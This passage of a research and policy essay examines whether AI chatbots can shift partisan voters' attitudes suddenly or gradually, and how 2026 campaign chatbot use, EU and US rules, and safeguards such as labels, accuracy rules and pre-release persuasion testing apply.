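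Researchers also use "involvement" for different things. *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change* (Tesser and Cowan, 1975) cites earlier experiments in which people who thought about something formed more extreme attitudes toward it than people who were distracted, as the network model implies. But in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), Chaiken made some people more involved by telling them they would later discuss the topic of a message. Those people changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. Expecting a discussion seems to have made them pay attention to the arguments, which is very different from a lifelong attachment to one side.

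Direct observations of jumps are rare. Van der Maas says there are plenty of anecdotes about sudden conversions, but that it is very hard to capture one in repeated measurements of an attitude. His examples of hysteresis come from perception, children's reasoning and reaction-time tasks. In one, two lights flash at opposite corners of a rectangle, then two more flash at the other corners, and people see the lights move either vertically or horizontally. When researchers slowly changed the rectangle's shape, people kept seeing the old direction for longer than expected, whichever way the shape was changing. This is good evidence that a mind can have two stable states, but perceiving motion is very different from supporting a party.

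Van der Maas also criticises his own model for implying that anyone who becomes involved in an issue must become extreme, or at best swing between extremes, when a good judge can be deeply involved in a case and remain neutral. The model is also difficult to test. *Quantitative Agent Based Model of Opinion Dynamics* points to the need to quantify information and involvement precisely, and *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) points to problems in fitting cusp models and comparing them with alternatives.

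### How to tell a jump from a slide

The table shows what researchers would expect if they gave a loyal voter one opposing argument after another and measured her rating of the candidate each time.

| Test | Steady slide | Threshold, then a slide | Two stable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after each argument | Falls by similar amounts | Stays level, then falls gradually | Falls a little, then drops |
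| Stopping while the rating is falling fast | Rating stays where it is | Rating stays where it is | Rating keeps moving until it reaches one side |
| Replacing the arguments with favourable ones | Rating rises along the same path | Rating rises along the same path | Rating stays low long after the balance of arguments has recovered |

The last two tests matter most, because a steep slide and a true jump can look identical in a series of ratings. If the arguments stopped partway, a voter on a steep slide could stay at whatever rating she had reached, while a voter in a jump would keep moving because the middle ratings are unstable.

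Most AI dialogue studies can't run any of these tests because they measure attitudes only once before and once after a single conversation. This gives one difference per person, and all three patterns can produce the same difference. Chatbots that make more claims tend to persuade people more, but this is also consistent with all three patterns.

Averages can also hide sudden changes. Suppose 100 supporters rate a candidate at 80 and then hear ten arguments. Each argument makes a different ten of them drop their rating to 20. The average falls steadily, by 6 points per argument, even though each person's rating changes all at once. To detect such changes, researchers would have to examine individual ratings, and in particular whether few people rate the candidate near the middle of the scale after the conversation. Even then, a gap in the middle could mean only that some people found the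 arguments convincing and others didn't.

People's views after the conversation are more revealing, because in the cusp model an involved person whose view has jumped keeps the new view when the chatbot stops, while someone whose view has only slid returns to her original one. In the British experiments comparing AI with expert debaters, most of the AI's average effect had faded by the follow-up months later, so lasting jumps were probably rare. But many participants may not have cared deeply about the policies discussed, and news or friends may have led some people to change their minds back.

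*Unfreezing attitudes*, a proposal for an experiment, suggests that answering a questionnaire before a message makes people think about the issue, which raises their attention and "freezes" their attitude. If so, the usual before-and-after design underestimates how far an AI can move people. The proposed experiment would compare people who answer questions before the message, well before it, or only afterwards. Asking for a rating after every argument might freeze attitudes even more.

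Researchers could avoid that problem by randomly assigning people to hear, say, 0, 5, 10, 20 or 40 opposing arguments over several days, and measuring their attitudes only at the end. A chatbot suits this well because it can keep the tone and quality of its arguments similar while the number changes. A second chatbot could then argue the other way, also with a randomly assigned number of arguments, to test whether people change back at the same point where they first changed. The experiment would need separate measures of involvement and party identity, taken weeks earlier. It would also need ratings of both candidates as well as voting intentions, because a person's vote can flip even when their attitudes shift gradually.

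## Which safeguards fit this evidence?

Campaigns already use chatbots to talk to voters, so lawmakers and AI developers have to choose safeguards before anyone knows whether beliefs have a tipping point. They can still ask how each safeguard would work and whether it would help committed opponents, loyal supporters or people in between.

### How campaigns used chatbots in 2026

In the 2026 American midterms, campaigns used conversational AI to text voters. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Javaid (2026) reports that a person usually writes the first message and a bot takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the bots as language models given campaign-approved material. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily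 Republican West Virginia, used them even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

Few of these texts led to conversations. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, a group aligned with the Democrats hired the company Convos to message more than 1 million voters. Deseret News (2026) reports that this produced more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. Another company, Vector Political, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per hundred voters for Convos and one per hundred texts for Vector Political.

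At that rate, even a persuasive chatbot would win few votes. In the experiment on Harris and Trump, stated votes differed by about 3 percentage points between people who talked to the rival chatbots, or 1.5 points per chatbot. Ten thousand conversations would change about 150 stated votes. The larger effects in Canada and Poland would imply 300 to 500. These estimates are rough because the vendors' figures don't show who replied or whether anyone changed their vote.

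General-purpose chatbots reached far more people. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults, roughly 20 million people, said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. Most political questions to chatbots seem to be factual, such as when the election is, and relatively few are about whom to vote for.

Campaigns also spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republicans made 90% of the ads. The ads failed to sway voters, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won his Senate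 race in Texas, but he might have won by more without them. The finding also may not apply to chatbots, which can answer objections as ads can't.

### What the rules say

The European Union's regulation on political advertising covers messages sent by any means by or on behalf of parties and candidates, so it very probably covers a campaign's chatbot. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Every political advertisement must have a prominent label showing who sponsored it and whether the sponsor used targeting. Online, a campaign may use personal data for targeting only if it collected the data directly from the person and she gave explicit consent specifically for political advertising. Even with her consent, it may not profile her using sensitive data, which under EU law includes political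 opinions.

The regulation has two gaps that matter for partisans. Parties don't need this consent to write to their own members, as long as they don't use personal data to choose which members get which message. The regulation also defines targeting as using personal data to decide who receives an advertisement, a definition that less clearly covers a chatbot that starts with the same message for everyone and then adapts to their replies.

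The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulation. *Article 5* prohibits AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, but only if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Under *Recital 29*, which explains the ban, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. A polite chatbot that gives mostly true reasons to vote for someone is therefore almost certainly legal, but one that deliberately sends the other side's voters to the wrong polling station might not be.

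A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, which are legal but must meet safety requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies chatbots used to persuade voters to support a candidate or policy as high-risk, regardless of who runs them or whether the persuasion works. The draft excludes systems that write campaign material for a party to review and deliver. The rules might therefore not apply when a volunteer pastes a model's replies into a chat, even though the voter would read the same words.

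The draft is less clear about general-purpose chatbots. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), explains that a chatbot falls outside the high-risk group if it refuses to give voting advice or provides only neutral facts about elections. A chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voting-advice tool, but EPD wants the Commission to say so plainly. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026. The high-risk rules apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Act's transparency duties, which include telling people they are talking to an AI, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt.

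The United States has no federal law on AI in elections. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey may soon require something similar. Deseret News counts 29 states that ban political deepfakes or require labels on AI content, but those laws don't affect how a chatbot describes a candidate.

AI developers also set rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's policy, revised in September 2025, allowed ordinary campaign material but not deception or voter targeting. Campaigns & Elections, a trade magazine, reported that OpenAI also outlined election safeguards before the midterms. A developer's ban could protect people of any political leaning, but a campaign can switch to another company's model or download one. Such bans also give a few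 companies power over political argument, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### Saying who is speaking

Disclosure is supposed to make people judge a speaker's claims with the speaker's interests in mind. Telling people only that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Naming the sponsor should have more effect, because warning people that an AI favours the other party does make it less persuasive.

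If so, naming the sponsor would mostly protect its committed opponents. It might even make the chatbot more persuasive to a loyal supporter, who trusts her own party. She would still benefit, because she would no longer mistake the chatbot for a neutral adviser.

A label is easy to add, although Campaigns & Elections also reports on a study in which AI disclaimers on campaign ads created mistrust. Timing is a more practical problem. If a person writes the first text and a bot answers the reply, a label that appears only in the first message may be far up the screen by the time the argument starts. A campaign could repeat the label when the bot takes over.

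Explicit warnings of political slant are harder to justify. In one experiment, they reduced persuasion by about a quarter among strong and weak partisans alike, but the AI was correcting mistakes, so the warnings made its corrections less effective. They also give parties an easy way to discredit any chatbot that contradicts them. A warning that a chatbot has instructions to persuade works without naming a party. It belongs only on systems that have such instructions, because on an ordinary assistant it would make people doubt accurate answers for no reason.

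### Preparing people for false claims

Inoculation, which prepares people for persuasive messages before they see them, can help partisans as well as the uncommitted. Prebunking, a form of inoculation, lowered Republicans' belief in rumours of election fraud. But someone has to know in advance which claims people will see, and the protection often fades.

Inoculation is best suited to predictable falsehoods that election officials can prepare for before each vote, such as rumours about voting machines or a false election date. It is much less suited to ordinary arguments about candidates, because a government that trained citizens to resist criticism of its own policies would be campaigning. It also does little for a supporter whose chatbot tells her true but one-sided things.

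### Limits on party data and memory

Preventing a chatbot from using a voter's party or past conversations when it answers political questions would make it harder for the chatbot to tailor its arguments to her or drift towards her side. This would mainly benefit loyal party supporters, whose assistants might otherwise flatter their political views.

Limiting assistants' use of personal data would probably have only a small benefit. In the British experiments, personal data added less than half a point to a conversation's effect, and ChatGPT's memory shifted its answers only slightly towards the user's party. A strict limit would also have drawbacks, because an assistant needs to know where someone lives to tell her what is on her ballot, and in at least one case memory made an answer more balanced.

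A narrower rule would avoid most of these drawbacks. When a person asks about candidates, an assistant could use her location and her question, but not a guess about her party. If she wants an answer based on her own values, she can state them. Privacy is a better reason for such a rule than the risk of persuasion. Campaign bots collect what voters tell them, and *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that data AI companies gathered in this cycle will help aim future ads at very specific audiences.

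### Accuracy and volume

Accuracy rules would affect what people learn more than how much they change their minds. In the contest between AI and expert debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A chatbot that stopped making false claims would probably persuade about as well, provided it had enough true ones to replace them.

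This safeguard would help opponents, supporters and everyone in between, because it doesn't rely on people noticing errors, which they rarely do. It would matter most to supporters, who have little reason to check good news about their own side. Deciding what counts as accurate is difficult, because many political claims are predictions or judgements, and a list of true facts can still mislead if it leaves out the important ones.

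Voting rules are a good place to start with safeguards, because questions such as the date of an election or the address of a polling station have one correct answer. Bode and Groome report an audit in which chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote, and who may vote, were generally about 92% to 95% accurate. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Even a 5% error rate is high for information that voters may act on without checking.

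Regulators could also limit how much a campaign's chatbot writes. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to a human typist's length and speed, it was 4.2 points (about 30%) less persuasive than the unrestricted version. But people also felt they had learned less, and the same limit would make a general assistant tiresome to use.

Campaign texts are already short. Convos has its bots write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. The unrestricted AI behind the British results averaged 294 words per reply, so those results may overstate what texting bots can do. A length limit would change little unless campaigns moved to a medium that allows longer messages.

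### Testing models before release

Developers should report a model's persuasive effect by party identity and by certainty, as well as on average, comparing people whose initial views are equally far from the message's position. If half the participants are committed, a model that moves everyone by 6 points has the same average effect as one that moves uncommitted people by 12 points and doesn't move committed people at all.

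Such tests need many more people. Suppose attitude changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. A developer then needs about 1,400 people, half of them in a control group, to have an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 3 points. It needs about 5,600 to have the same chance of detecting a 3-point *difference* between the effects on strong and weak partisans, because it has to compare four groups instead of two. A large company can afford a test of that size, and academics have already run several larger experiments.

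The tests should also cover chatbots that take the user's side, and measure actions as well as opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. A test that measured only attitudes would have missed this increase in donations. However, the study involved charity rather than politics, and neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

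A model can also become more persuasive after its release. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions up to 27%. Developers should therefore test the most persuasive version that a campaign could reasonably build, as well as the ordinary version. However, a published ranking of persuasive models would help campaigns choose which one to buy. Developers could publish the effects on each group and give the prompts and training methods only to independent evaluators.

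### What a tipping point would change

If enough contact could make a loyal voter switch sides suddenly and lastingly, tests of a single conversation would miss the danger. A person might barely move after nine conversations and switch after the tenth. Regulators would then need to know how often a campaign had contacted each person, because ten conversations each with ten people could win over more voters than one conversation each with a hundred.

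Repeated contact can matter even without a tipping point. Suppose each conversation moves a voter 5 points and 40% of that movement remains after a month, roughly as in the British experiments on GPT-4o. If the effects add together and the conversations continue until her attitude levels off, the results are as follows.

| Conversations | Movement just after the latest one | Movement a month after they stop |
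|---|---|---|
| One | 5.0 points | 2.0 points |
| One a month | 8.3 points | 3.3 points |
| One every 15 days | 13.6 points | 5.4 points |
| One a week | 26.0 points | 10.4 points |

The weekly figures are surely too high, because later conversations would repeat earlier arguments and the voter's views would have less room to change. But they show why we can't judge the effect of an assistant that someone uses every day from a single conversation.

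The two theories differ most on whether persuasion lasts. If attitudes change gradually and the effect fades, a campaign has to keep talking to people until the election, and limits on its reach in the last weeks would do the most good. If attitudes can change suddenly and stay changed, contact a year earlier could matter just as much, and ending it wouldn't bring the old attitude back, so regulators would have to act before the change happened.

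The evidence for lasting jumps is too weak to justify a legal limit on how many arguments a voter may hear, but it justifies collecting better data. EU rules already require notices for targeted political ads to state how many people received them, but a total doesn't show whether a few people received most of the messages. Campaigns could publish how many people had one conversation with their chatbot, how many had ten and how many had fifty. These counts would reveal heavy contact without giving the government records of anyone's political conversations.

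### Should anyone restrict persuasion by true arguments?

Many people would object that regulators should stay out of most of this. When an opponent hears accurate facts and changes her mind, democracy is working as it should. The European Commission's draft guidelines call political influencing a legitimate activity. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap chatbots could also help a small charity or a local campaign compete with richer rivals. They add that existing political advocacy is often selective or misleading, so it is fairer to compare AI with the leaflets and advertisements it would replace than with a perfectly balanced discussion.

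This is a strong argument against banning persuasive AI or capping how convincing it may be. It is weaker against labels and accuracy rules, which leave a campaign free to make any true argument. The harder case is when one campaign can afford millions of good conversations that are truthful but one-sided, and its rival can't. Limits on spending or reach may suit that problem better than rules about AI, because human canvassers would create much the same problem.

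A safeguard that makes people harder to persuade can also keep them from correcting mistaken beliefs. Suppose one chatbot moves people 8 points towards a true claim and another moves them 8 points towards a false one. A general warning that halves both effects would leave people 4 points less misled by the second chatbot, but also 4 points less informed by the first. An accuracy rule that cuts only the second chatbot's effect, say to 2 points, would keep the full benefit of the first. Researchers should therefore test every safeguard on both kinds of chatbot. Most experiments on warnings so far have tested only one kind.

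By that standard, the evidence already supports clear labels for campaign chatbots, accurate answers about voting, and release tests that measure effects on partisans and other people separately. These measures have few drawbacks, and the case for them doesn't depend on whether commitment protects people. It is also reasonable, mainly for privacy, to keep chatbots from using guesses about a user's party when they answer questions about candidates. Warnings that a chatbot favours one party need more caution, because they also make people resist corrections. A ban on true political arguments by AI would hinder correction much more, and partisans with mistaken beliefs would lose one of the few sources shown to change their minds.
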